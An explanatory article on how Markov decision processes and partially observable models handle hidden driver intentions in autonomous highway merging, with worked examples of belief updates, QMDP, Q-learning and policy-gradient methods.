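# What Markov Decision Processes Leave Out of Real Driving, and How That Affects Learned Driving Policies

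## The Markov decision process and what it leaves out of a merge

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step, an agent sees the state of its world, picks an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and moves to a new state. Operations researchers developed the model, and it is the starting point for most of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Engineers apply it to driverless cars because driving is also a series of small choices, made every second or so, such as whether to speed up, hold back, change lane or wait. The model assumes that the agent sees the present state in full and that this state contains everything in the past that bears on the future, which is only roughly true in traffic.

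A driverless car on a ramp has to join a main road where traffic is moving nose to tail at about 5 metres per second. One gap looks possible, but the driver behind it has priority and may either slow down to let the car in or close the gap. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) simulated merges of this kind in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*. Some of the gaps were under 2 metres, so the car could merge only if another driver yielded.

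An MDP of this merge has five parts. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard definitions, and the simulated merge supplies the contents:

- The states, $S$. One state $s$ lists every car's distance to the merge point, its speed and its acceleration.
- The actions, $A$. The ramp car can change its acceleration by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 m/s², brake hard at 4 m/s², or release the brake.
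- The transition probabilities, $T(s,a,s')$: the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- The reward, $R$. Reaching a point 50 metres past the merge earns 1, and a collision costs 1.
- The discount factor, $\gamma$, here 0.95. A reward $n$ steps away counts for $0.95^n$ of its face value, so a merge completed in ten steps is worth about 0.60 and one completed in twenty about 0.36. Nothing else in the set-up penalises dawdling.

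The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the transitions:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The Markov property holds when, given the present state and action, the past does not help predict what happens next. Whether it holds depends on what one chooses to put in the state. If the state leaves out something relevant, the property fails, however orderly the world is.

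A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its value in a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_\pi(s')$$

For the ramp car, this is roughly the chance of merging, discounted by the time it takes, minus the chance of a crash. Kaelbling and colleagues cite Howard's result that in an infinite-horizon discounted MDP, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. The best memoryless policy therefore does as well as any policy that uses the car's history, provided that the state is Markov.

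### Same positions, different futures

In the simulation of Bouton and colleagues, each driver has a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. If the ramp car's time to the merge point is less than $c$ times that of a driver on the main road, the driver treats the ramp car as the car in front and makes room. Otherwise the driver follows the car actually in front and ignores the ramp car.

Suppose the driver is 20 metres from the merge point and the ramp car is 15 metres from it, both travelling at 5 m/s, so they are 4 and 3 seconds away. A driver with $c = 0.9$ starts to yield at once, because 3 is less than $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. A driver with $c = 0.2$ does nothing until the ramp car is about a quarter of a second from the merge point, which is far too late. The two scenes start with the same positions and speeds but differ a second later.

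An MDP built on positions and speeds has only one row of transition probabilities for both scenes. At best, that row describes an average over drivers, which matches no single driver. The Markov property also fails. If the driver behind the gap has slowed slightly over the last second, that is evidence about the next second that the latest positions and speeds do not contain. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point with a robot lost in an office building. If it acts on its latest observation alone, it must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach". Adding some randomness helps a little by stopping the robot from going round in a loop, but it still needs memory.

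The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard way to model information the car cannot observe directly. A POMDP keeps the five parts of the MDP and adds a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The true state includes the driver's cooperation level, but the observation, which is what the sensors and software report at one moment, covers only positions and speeds.

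Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each state the world might be in. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each action and observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief to predict how likely each new state is. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

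In the merge this comes down to a contest between two hypotheses about each driver. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the driver is cooperative. Bouton and colleagues simulate one step ahead under $c=1$ and again under $c=0$, compare both predictions with what the sensors then report, and set

$$\theta' = \frac{\Pr(o' \mid o, c=1)\,\theta}{\Pr(o' \mid o, c=1)\,\theta + \Pr(o' \mid o, c=0)\,(1-\theta)}$$

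Suppose a cooperative driver would now be doing 4 m/s and an uncooperative one 5 m/s, and the measured speed is 4.2 m/s. The filter uses a spread of 1 m/s for speeds, so this reading, counting speed alone, moves $\theta$ from 0.5 to about 0.57. Five equally informative readings would bring it to 0.82. The spread had to be added by hand because the simulated drivers follow the rule exactly, and without it a single observation would settle the question. Human drivers don't follow the rule exactly. The filter's two hypotheses also simplify even the simulation, in which $c$ can take any value from 0 to 1.

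The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail of the past would improve its predictions or its expected reward. Beliefs therefore form a Markov process of their own, and a POMDP turns into an MDP whose states are beliefs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) restates the known results that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon, which in practice rules out exact answers for large problems, and undecidable for an infinite one. Driving planners that use beliefs therefore have to approximate.

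### What the usual state vector omits

Cooperation is one missing variable among several, and they do not all damage the model in the same way.

Intention is what a driver is about to do, such as yield or close the gap. Sensors cannot measure it directly, and it can change within seconds, so even a correct inference can soon be out of date. In *Uncovering Interpretable Internal States of Merging Tasks at Highway On-Ramps*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for it in 789 merges extracted from about 95 minutes of video of a Chinese on-ramp. They fitted a model in which a hidden state, changing over time, generates the visible motion. Three hidden states were enough to describe a merge in terms a person can interpret. These states describe the interaction as a whole, not any one driver. The researchers had also classed all 789 merges as courteous, so the study provides little evidence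 about drivers who refuse to yield.

Driving style, such as the following distance a driver prefers or how much the driver minds holding others up, lasts longer than intention. Like intention, it breaks the model by making identical scenes unfold differently, but evidence of a driver's style from a minute ago is still useful.

How quickly a driver responds depends on attention. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) includes both attention and aggressiveness in each driver's hidden state. Even an alert driver takes about a second to react, so the driver is responding to the scene of a second ago, or of three seconds ago if they were looking at a phone. The cars' current positions show neither that earlier scene nor the length of the delay.

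Occlusion, the hiding of a road user by another object, leaves that road user out of the state vector entirely. When a motorcycle emerges from behind a lorry, it appears in the state with nothing in the previous state to account for it.

Sensor noise and delay come from the ramp car's own equipment. If each speed reading contains an error, the average of the last ten readings is usually a better estimate of a steady speed than the latest one, so the past is again informative. Delay makes even the newest reading slightly out of date, so to estimate the current situation, the software must also account for the commands it has issued since that reading was taken.

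The last omission is the reaction of other drivers to the merging car. Reaction by itself is no trouble for an MDP, whose transition probabilities depend on the action. The trouble comes when a designer first predicts where the other cars will go and only afterwards plans a path around them, which cuts the dependence out. In dense traffic such a car finds no gap and freezes on the ramp, because the gap would open only in response to its own move. In the example above, a car that speeds up shortens its time to the merge point and so brings more drivers under their yielding threshold. How many depends on their cooperation levels, which are hidden. (If the other drivers are learning too, the transition probabilities themselves drift and the problem becomes a game.)

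Published driving POMDPs restore some of these variables but omit others, so they can be incomplete too. Bouton and colleagues hide the cooperation level but give the car perfect readings of the neighbours within its range. Arbabi and colleagues add sensor noise but say occlusion is out of scope. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreamer-SAC*, cite both intentions and occluded stretches of road as reasons for using a POMDP, and use a camera image and laser range readings as observations.

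### Driving style as a few hidden numbers

To simulate traffic, or to infer what sort of driver sits behind the gap, one needs a formula that turns style into motion. The usual choice for speed is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised to reproduce jams on German freeways. In the form that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, use, a driver's acceleration is

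$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the gap to the car in front and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. These three are visible, while the other parameters describe the driver: the desired speed $v_0$, the desired time gap $T$, the distance $s_0$ kept at a standstill, the maximum acceleration $a$ and the comfortable braking rate $b$. The first two terms in the bracket make the driver accelerate towards the desired speed and level off there. The third makes the driver brake when the gap $s$ falls short of the desired gap $s^*$, which grows with speed and grows further if the car ahead is slower.

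Lane changes need a second rule. MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", first applies a safety test: the car that would end up behind must not have to brake harder than a limit $b_{\text{safe}}$. It then weighs advantages, all measured in acceleration:

$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The tilde marks the acceleration each driver would have after the change. The subscript $c$ stands for the driver deciding, $n$ for the new follower and $o$ for the old one. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the two followers count. According to *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010), the threshold on the right prevents changes that would bring only a marginal advantage.

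Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, combined the two rules and gave typical values for three kinds of driver, adapted from Kesting and colleagues:

| Hidden number | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Desired time gap (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Standstill distance (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
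| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Lane-change threshold (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Suppose each of these drivers is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a car at the same speed, and a car on the ramp wants to merge between them. Under the formula, the timid driver brakes at about 1.1 m/s², the normal driver slows at about 0.4 m/s², and the aggressive driver accelerates at nearly 1 m/s². After two seconds at those rates, the timid and aggressive drivers would be about 4 metres apart, roughly the length of a car. Differences in politeness also lead the drivers to act differently. Suppose a lane change would raise a driver's acceleration by 0.5 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 0.7 and raise the old follower's by 0.1. The aggressive driver changes lanes, the normal driver does too, though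 by a small margin, and the timid driver stays in the same lane.

Given its hidden parameters, this kind of simulated driver is Markov, since its acceleration depends only on the present speed, gap and closing rate. But Kesting and colleagues point to observations that most real drivers leave longer gaps after some time in a jam. They model this with a running average of how freely the driver has been moving, with a memory of about five minutes. After a long standstill, the desired time gap grows by a factor of 1.8, so a driver who normally keeps 1.5 seconds would keep 2.7. Two drivers of the same type, at the same speed and distance, can therefore behave differently because one of them has just come out of a queue.

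These models have two further limitations. First, nobody has measured the lane-change parameters well. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) takes MOBIL's standard values from the literature because lane changes are too rare in its highway recordings to estimate them reliably. Second, both rules describe drivers who never crash, so a policy tested only against them is never tested against a driver who fails to look. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found no suitable model of how people behave just before a collision, so they counted hard braking and very slow driving as the unsafe events instead.

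### Adding the variable or keeping the history

One can repair a state that is not Markov either by adding the missing variable or by keeping a record of the past from which the variable's effects can be inferred.

Adding the variable to the state is simple when a sensor can measure it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer include sideways speed because a car in their simulation always completes a lane change once it has begun, so sideways speed shows which cars are committed. Sensors cannot measure cooperation or politeness directly. A simulator can give the policy the true value, but on a real road the designer can only add an estimate. Bouton and colleagues do this by giving their policy the probability $\theta$ for each observed driver, along with the positions and speeds. The method requires someone to name the hidden variable beforehand and describe how drivers with each value of it behave, and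 the estimate will be wrong if that description is wrong.

Keeping the history avoids that commitment. In principle, the policy receives every past action and observation. Since that record keeps growing, designers compress it, often with a recurrent neural network that updates a summary at each step. Li and colleagues train such a summary to predict the next observations, the rewards and the end of the episode. This training does not require any part of the summary to represent another driver's intention. If yielding and non-yielding drivers were rare in the training data, or if telling them apart seldom improved the predictions, the summary may not distinguish them.

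Neither repair helps at first, before the driver behind the gap has done anything informative. The best available belief about that driver is then the driver mix (the proportions of yielding, aggressive and other drivers on that road), adjusted for any clues in the setting.

Many driving policies use neither repair. Bouton and colleagues write that standard reinforcement learning assumes full observability, treating observations as the states of an MDP, but that memoryless policies are often still competitive. How much the assumption degrades a policy depends on the traffic and the task.

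### Hidden facts and fresh chance

An MDP can still handle uncertainty. Its transitions are probabilities, so there may be, in the words of Kaelbling and colleagues, "a great deal of uncertainty" about what an action will do. An MDP excludes only uncertainty about the current state.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer use the statistical distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which learning can reduce, and aleatory uncertainty, which it cannot. Their simulated drivers have both. Each driver has fixed style parameters, such as a preferred time gap, and also receives a random nudge to its acceleration at every step, up to 0.7 m/s² either way for a normal driver. Watching for a minute will reveal the preferred time gap but won't help predict the next nudge. The nudges also make the time gap slower to learn. Intention falls somewhere between the two, because watching reduces the uncertainty but the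 driver can still change their mind.

An MDP whose states contain only positions and speeds still has to account for epistemic uncertainty about each driver's style, and Sunberg and Kochenderfer describe two ways of doing this wrong. The first is to redraw every driver's style from the whole population at each time step. They note that fitting transition probabilities for positions and speeds to data pooled from all drivers produces this model, so a designer can easily make the mistake without noticing. Suppose half of all drivers yield and half do not. The chance that the driver behind the gap refuses to yield for ten steps in a row is 1 in 1,024 if each driver's type is redrawn at every step, but 1 in 2 if the type is fixed. The redrawn model therefore underestimates the chance that a driver will keep refusing, and it underestimates the chance that a driver will keep yielding by the same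 amount.

The second way is to treat the hidden fact as known, for instance by giving every driver the normal values from the table. The resulting plans are overconfident because they depend on room that an aggressive driver will not leave.

Both versions also remove any reason to gather information. In a POMDP, an action can both change the world and provide information. For example, a car can edge towards the gap and watch whether the driver behind it eases off, perhaps giving up a little time or comfort to find out. This information is useless if the driver's type changes at every step, because it is out of date before the car can act on it, and unnecessary if the type is already known.

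## A worked merge: what ignoring intention costs

In a merge with one other driver and invented rewards, we can calculate by hand how much it helps to know that driver's intention. In this example, 70% of drivers yield to a merging car and 30% close the gap. The driver does not change their mind during an attempt, which is one approach to one driver, however it ends. Merging earns a reward of 10 if the driver yields and −100 if they don't, because the cars collide. Giving up earns 0. Rewards are not discounted.

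The payoffs come from the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain POMDPs. An agent stands in front of two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Before choosing, the agent can listen for a penalty of 1.

Let $b$ be the car's belief that the driver will yield. Merging is then worth

$$10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100$$

which is positive only when $b$ is above 10/11, or about 91%.

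A car that could see each driver's intention would merge in front of the 70% who yield and give up the merge otherwise. Its average reward of 7 per attempt is the highest any policy can achieve.

A planner that averages over drivers values merging at $110 \times 0.7 - 100 = -23$, so it gives up every time, earning 0 and staying on the ramp. A planner that assumes every driver is normal and will therefore yield values merging at 10, so it always merges. Its true average is −23 because it crashes in 30% of attempts.

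The averaging planner's calculation is correct. If the car can only merge or give up, and the only information available is the driver mix, giving up is the right decision. The planner falls 7 short of the ceiling because it has no way to get more information about this particular driver.

### Paying to find out

The car now has a third action, a nudge, in which it edges towards the gap for a second and watches the driver behind. A nudge carries a penalty of 1 for lost time and comfort. In response, 90% of yielding drivers ease off, and 90% of the others hold their speed.

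The driver eases off with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. If that happens, the belief rises by Bayes' rule to $0.63/0.66$, or about 0.955, which is above the break-even point, and merging is worth 5. If the driver holds speed, the belief drops to about 0.21 and the car abandons the merge. The plan is worth $0.66 \times 5 - 1 = 2.3$. The car still crashes in 3% of attempts, when a driver who means to close the gap eases off first.

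The car could nudge a second time only if the driver eased off after the first nudge. If the driver eases off again, the belief rises to about 0.995. The plan's value rises to about 3.7, and crashes fall to 0.3% of attempts. But the car now gives up on more drivers who would have let it in, because a yielding driver has two chances to give a misleading response. A more patient plan recovers most of those merges by nudging until one kind of response has occurred two more times than the other, then merging or giving up accordingly. This plan takes about 2.4 nudges per attempt and has a value of about 4.1, the highest possible with these actions. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same rule for the tiger problem, where the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

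| Plan | Safe merges | Crashes | Value per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the driver's intention | 70% | 0% | 7 |
| Average over drivers | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Assume the driver yields | 70% | 30% | −23 |
| One nudge | 63% | 3% | 2.3 |
| Second nudge after a yielding response | 57% | 0.3% | 3.7 |
| Nudge until one response leads by two | 69% | 0.4% | 4.1 |

Gathering information helps only if it can change what the car does. From a starting belief $b$, the one-nudge plan has a value of $19b - 11$, which beats both merging at once and giving up at once when $b$ is between about 0.58 and 0.98. At a starting belief of 0.7, a single nudge is better than deciding at once only if the response is right at least 84% of the time. If responses are less reliable, the car needs more of them. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the agent had to hear the tiger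 five more times on one side than on the other before it acted.

The example is easier than a real merge in several ways. It makes a crash only ten times as bad as a successful merge is good, and a real crash is far worse than that. With a crash penalty of 10,000, the break-even belief would be 99.9%, and yielding responses would have to outnumber the others by four before the car merged. The calculation also treats each response as independent evidence. A driver who eased off the first time because they were looking for a turning may well do so again for the same reason, so the second nudge gives the car less information than the calculation assumes. Drivers also change their minds. If one yielding driver in twenty did so just before the merge, a belief of 0.995 would correspond to only a 0.945 chance of yielding, and the value of merging would drop from 9.4 to 3.9.

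### QMDP and its flaw

Searching through every sequence of nudges and responses is easy with one driver and quickly becomes expensive with several. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut called QMDP. It first solves the problem as if the car could see everything, which gives a score $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each fully known state $s$. It then averages those scores over the belief and takes the best action:

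$$\pi_{\text{QMDP}}(b) = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

The average accounts for the car's current uncertainty about the driver's intention, so merging still scores −23 at a belief of 0.7. But the scores being averaged are calculated as if the car will know that intention from the next step onwards. Sunberg and Kochenderfer describe QMDP as the optimal solution to an imaginary problem in which the state is uncertain at this step and visible afterwards.

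Suppose the car can also wait, with a penalty of 0.5, and that waiting reveals nothing. QMDP assumes the car will have full knowledge after either a wait or a nudge, and full knowledge is worth 7. It scores waiting at $7 - 0.5 = 6.5$ and nudging at $7 - 1 = 6$, so the car waits. The belief is still 0.7 at the next step, so the scores are the same and the car waits again. Ten waits add up to a penalty of 5 without changing the belief. Even if the car reached a belief of 0.995, QMDP would score waiting at 9.45 and merging at 9.42, so the car would still wait.

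If waiting is removed from the list, QMDP picks the plan in the last row of the table. It nudges at the right moments, but only because a nudge is now the only way to reach the next step with the merge still open, not because the nudge reveals information. How badly QMDP fails depends on whether a low-penalty action competes with the informative one. On a real road, holding speed and watching is such an action, but it usually reveals something too, since other drivers show their habits without prompting. That helps explain why QMDP can come close to fuller planners in simulated traffic.

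### Training builds in the driver mix

So far the car has been given the share of drivers who yield, 70%. A policy that learns from experience has to pick up the mix of drivers implicitly from its training traffic, so nobody can read that share from the finished policy.

The simplest car can only merge or give up. If it trains where 95% of drivers yield, merging has an average reward of $110 \times 0.95 - 100 = 4.5$, so it learns to always merge. On a road where 70% yield, the same policy averages −23 per attempt, and its crash rate rises from 5% to 30%. The scene behind the gap looks the same on both roads, so the car can't use its observation to distinguish them. A policy trained where 70% yield learns to stay on the ramp, even on the road where 95% of drivers would yield.

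Merging breaks even when 91% of drivers yield, so small differences in the training data can reverse the policy. If the share who yield rises from 90% to 92%, the average result of merging goes from a loss of 1 to a gain of 1.2, and the car learns to always merge instead of never merging.

Nudging reduces the harm from a wrong starting belief about how many drivers yield, but doesn't eliminate it. The best nudging policy for a road with 95% yielders starts with a high probability that the driver will yield, so it merges as soon as yielding responses outnumber the others by one. On the road with 70% yielders, that policy still earns about 2.2 per attempt, but it crashes in 3.3% of attempts, about nine times as often as the policy designed for that road. The driver's responses correct most of the mistaken starting belief, but the policy still merges on too little evidence.

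### Q-learning and scenes that look alike

The figures above were all calculated using known rules. A learning program instead has to find its policy from experience, and some learning methods rely on the Markov property more than others.

Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods, keeps an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in scene $o$. After each step it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus its own estimate for the scene that follows:

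$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $o'$ the next scene and $\alpha$ the size of the correction. Updating one estimate from the next lets the car learn from much less experience, because it doesn't have to finish a drive before learning from the beginning. This works if $o'$ contains everything that matters for the future. If $o'$ looks the same whether the other driver is yielding or hostile, the estimate for $o'$ averages over both, and the update loses whatever $o$ had revealed about the driver.

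A small change to the merge shows the effect. After a nudge, the driver either eases off or holds speed, but a second later both kinds of driver are back at the same speed and distance, which we call the level scene. The car can merge only from the level scene but can give up at any point. A memoryless policy can still earn 2.3, as much as the one-nudge plan, by giving up at once if the driver holds speed, carrying on if the driver eases off, and merging whenever it reaches the level scene. It doesn't need to remember how the driver responded, because it reaches the level scene only with drivers who eased off.

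Q-learning can miss it if, during training, the car explores by carrying on equally often after either response. Then 70% of the drivers in the level scene are yielders, so merging there averages −23 and the best action is to give up, which scores 0. Carrying on after either response leads to the level scene with no reward on the way, so it also scores 0. A nudge therefore scores −1, and the car learns to give up at the start.

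Starting Q-learning from the good policy does not help. Merging from the level scene now correctly scores 5, since about 95% of the drivers there will yield. But carrying on after a driver has held speed also leads to the level scene, so the update gives that action the same score of 5. The car then starts carrying on even when a driver has just held speed, though merging with such drivers is worth about −77.

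Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what Q-learning converges to in general. If the car explores with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action, its estimates converge to an average over the hidden states behind each observation, weighted by how often each state occurred during training. Changing the exploration policy changes the values they converge to, which does not happen in an MDP.

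Many present-day systems feed the learner a stack of recent frames or the summary from a recurrent network in place of a single observation. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, proved a similar result for such summaries. Q-learning converges to the solution of an artificial MDP whose states are the summaries. Its rewards are

$$r_\mu(z,a) = \sum_s r(s,a)\,\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$$

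where $z$ is the summary and $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$ is how often the true state was $s$ when the summary was $z$, under the exploration policy $\mu$. The transitions are averages of the same kind. In the merge, this amounts to redrawing the driver's intention each time a scene comes up, the same mistake as fitting one model to pooled data. Q-learning makes it automatically whenever the summary fails to separate the drivers.

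Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) write that Q-learning copes well with small violations of the Markov property, though in some simple environments it oscillates and never settles. Singh and colleagues reject the general hope that performance declines gradually as the property fails. Their counterexample has only two hidden states, which look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the world to the other state, while the other action gives −1 and changes nothing, and the two actions swap roles between the states.

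With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that sees the state earns 20. The best fixed choice of action earns −18, even when the agent starts in the better state, and tossing a coin at every step earns 0. An agent that alternates between the two actions earns at least 18, so remembering only its last action recovers nearly all of the loss. The loss grows in proportion to the payoffs, so it has no upper limit. The size of the breach a hidden variable causes depends on the payoffs attached to it, and in a merge the worst payoff is a crash.

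It helps to look further ahead by crediting each scene with the total reward that actually followed. A learner that did this would get an average of 5 for carrying on and merging after a driver eases off, and −77 after the driver holds speed. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Q-learning often does poorly when observations are incomplete, while sarsa(λ), which relies more on total reward, often does very well.

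Another remedy is to treat the last few observations together as the state. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) cites a proof that Q-learning on such a window comes close to the optimum under filter stability, which roughly means that the initial belief matters less as new observations arrive. A window of a few seconds may well capture a driver easing off, but it will miss the same driver's refusal to let someone in a minute earlier.

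### Policy gradients without the Markov property

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using the table of estimates. They repeatedly shift the policy's parameters, $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the average reward. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) asked which methods work without the Markov property, because they doubted that other road users would satisfy it. They concluded that policy gradients don't need the property, but methods that learn value estimates or a model of the transitions do. They called this "more an observation than a novel derivation", since the policy gradient formula was already well known.

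Let $\bar o$ stand for a whole drive, with its observations $o_1, o_2, \dots$ and actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$, and let $R(\bar o)$ be its total reward. The theorem says that

$$\hat\nabla = R(\bar o)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. A single drive may point the wrong way, but the average over many drives points the right way, whatever the other drivers' behaviour depends on.

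The proof starts from the probability of the whole drive, which is a product of two kinds of factor:

$$P_\theta(\bar o) = \prod_t \Pr(o_t \mid \text{everything before } t)\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

The first kind describes the world, including other drivers with their memories and intentions, and the second describes the car's own policy. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes every term for the world, because those terms do not contain $\theta$. Only the policy's terms remain, and the car can compute them without knowing anything about why other drivers act as they do. The proof never requires the next observation to depend only on the latest one.

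The proof requires the other drivers' rules of behaviour to stay the same when $\theta$ changes. The drivers may still react to what the car does, because its past actions are part of "everything before $t$". But if the other cars run the same policy that is being trained, their behaviour depends on $\theta$ and those terms no longer vanish. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues simulated a double merge, where cars from two sides cross into each other's lanes. They trained one group of cars against a second group with a fixed policy, then swapped the groups, and repeated this for ten rounds. They present the simulation as a demonstration on proprietary software that others could not reproduce, so the theorem is the stronger part of their case.

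The merge without nudges illustrates the formula. Suppose the policy merges with probability $q$, which rises with $\theta$ along the usual logistic curve, and that $q$ is currently 0.5. The expected reward is $-23q$, so its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $-23 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = -5.75$. The car doesn't have these values, so it estimates the slope from its own attempts. It merges in front of a yielding driver in 35% of attempts, each giving a slope estimate of +5, and crashes in 15%, each giving −50. It gives up the other 50%, which give 0. The average is $1.75 - 7.5 = -5.75$, so the car gets the true slope without learning which drivers meant to yield.

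Individual estimates are very noisy, and more than a third of those attempts push the policy towards merging. The noise grows as drives involve more decisions (the double merge has about 250) and as crashes become rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that to keep the chance of a crash to one in a billion, the penalty for a crash must far exceed a billion, which raises the variance of the total reward above a billion. At that crash rate, a learner would need about a billion drives, on average, to see one crash. The researchers therefore take collision avoidance out of the learned part of the system.

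Following an unbiased gradient can also lead, at best, to the best policy in the class the designer chose, and it may stop at a local optimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that they do not claim their class of policies contains the optimal one. In the merge, a policy that can only merge or give up will learn to give up every time, for a value of 0, even though its gradient is correct. If it could also nudge and remember two responses, it could reach a value of 3.7. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a result by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general.

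### Critics bring the assumption back

Few practical systems use the formula unmodified. To reduce the noise, actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and use its estimates in place of the total reward of each drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that many of these variants assume the Markov property. Like Q-learning, a critic that updates one estimate from the next makes errors when different situations look alike, and those errors carry over into the policy. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) calls the resulting error in the value estimates "aliasing bias".

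*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) measures how much harm this can do in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The agent tries to hold a visible number near zero while a hidden number keeps pushing it away. A good memoryless policy pushes back in proportion to the visible number, with a strength of about 1.65, and its cost is only 10.4% higher than the best possible controller's. But the resting point of actor-critic learning is a strength of about 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than the good policy's.

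The critic causes the error. The visible number keeps fluctuating however hard the agent pushes, and the critic has no term for the hidden cause. It therefore attributes the persistent fluctuation to the visible number itself and overestimates, by a factor of 15, how sharply cost rises as that number moves away from zero. The policy then pushes much too hard. Gözel started six runs at the best strength, and all six drifted away from it, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. The merge car that began with a good policy and learned to drive in front of refusers went wrong in a similar way.

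Making the learner look further ahead before it relied on its own estimates removed the problem, whereas adding memory did not help in these experiments. Gözel does not claim that memory is useless in general, and the merge car needs it to count responses. The percentages come from a problem with two numbers and no other drivers, so they do not predict the loss in traffic. The result does show that a learned policy can perform much worse than a good policy in the same class, so a designer who blames missing memory may be fixing the wrong part.

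Another remedy is possible in simulation, where each driver's intention is available. The designer can show it to the critic during training and withhold it from the policy, which won't have it on the road. Gözel's calculations confirm that a critic with the full state follows the true gradient for a memoryless policy. If the policy has memory, however, that critic can be biased. Consider a driver who will refuse. A car that has counted two misleading responses is about to merge and crash, while a car that has counted two refusals is about to give up. The true state is the same in both cases, so a critic that sees nothing else must give them the same value. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that giving the critic the policy's memory as well as the true state removes the bias. In tests with one quadrotor chasing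 another, this did only slightly better than a critic with the true state alone, and only in the arena with walls, where the chaser's memory held information that the state did not.

### Learning on beliefs

In principle, any method designed for MDPs can avoid this problem by using the belief as its state. A correct belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so scenes that look alike but follow different histories get different beliefs. In the merge, Q-learning on beliefs would distinguish a level scene with a belief of 0.955 from one with a belief of 0.21, and would learn to merge only from the first.

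In *Belief state separated reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicle decision making under uncertainty*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied this to simulated three-lane traffic. One network estimates the distribution of the true state from past observations and actions, and an actor-critic method learns to drive from that estimate. They argue that an ordinary recurrent policy has to learn what to remember and how to drive at the same time, so it does both worse. Their method earned a higher average reward than existing reinforcement learning methods.

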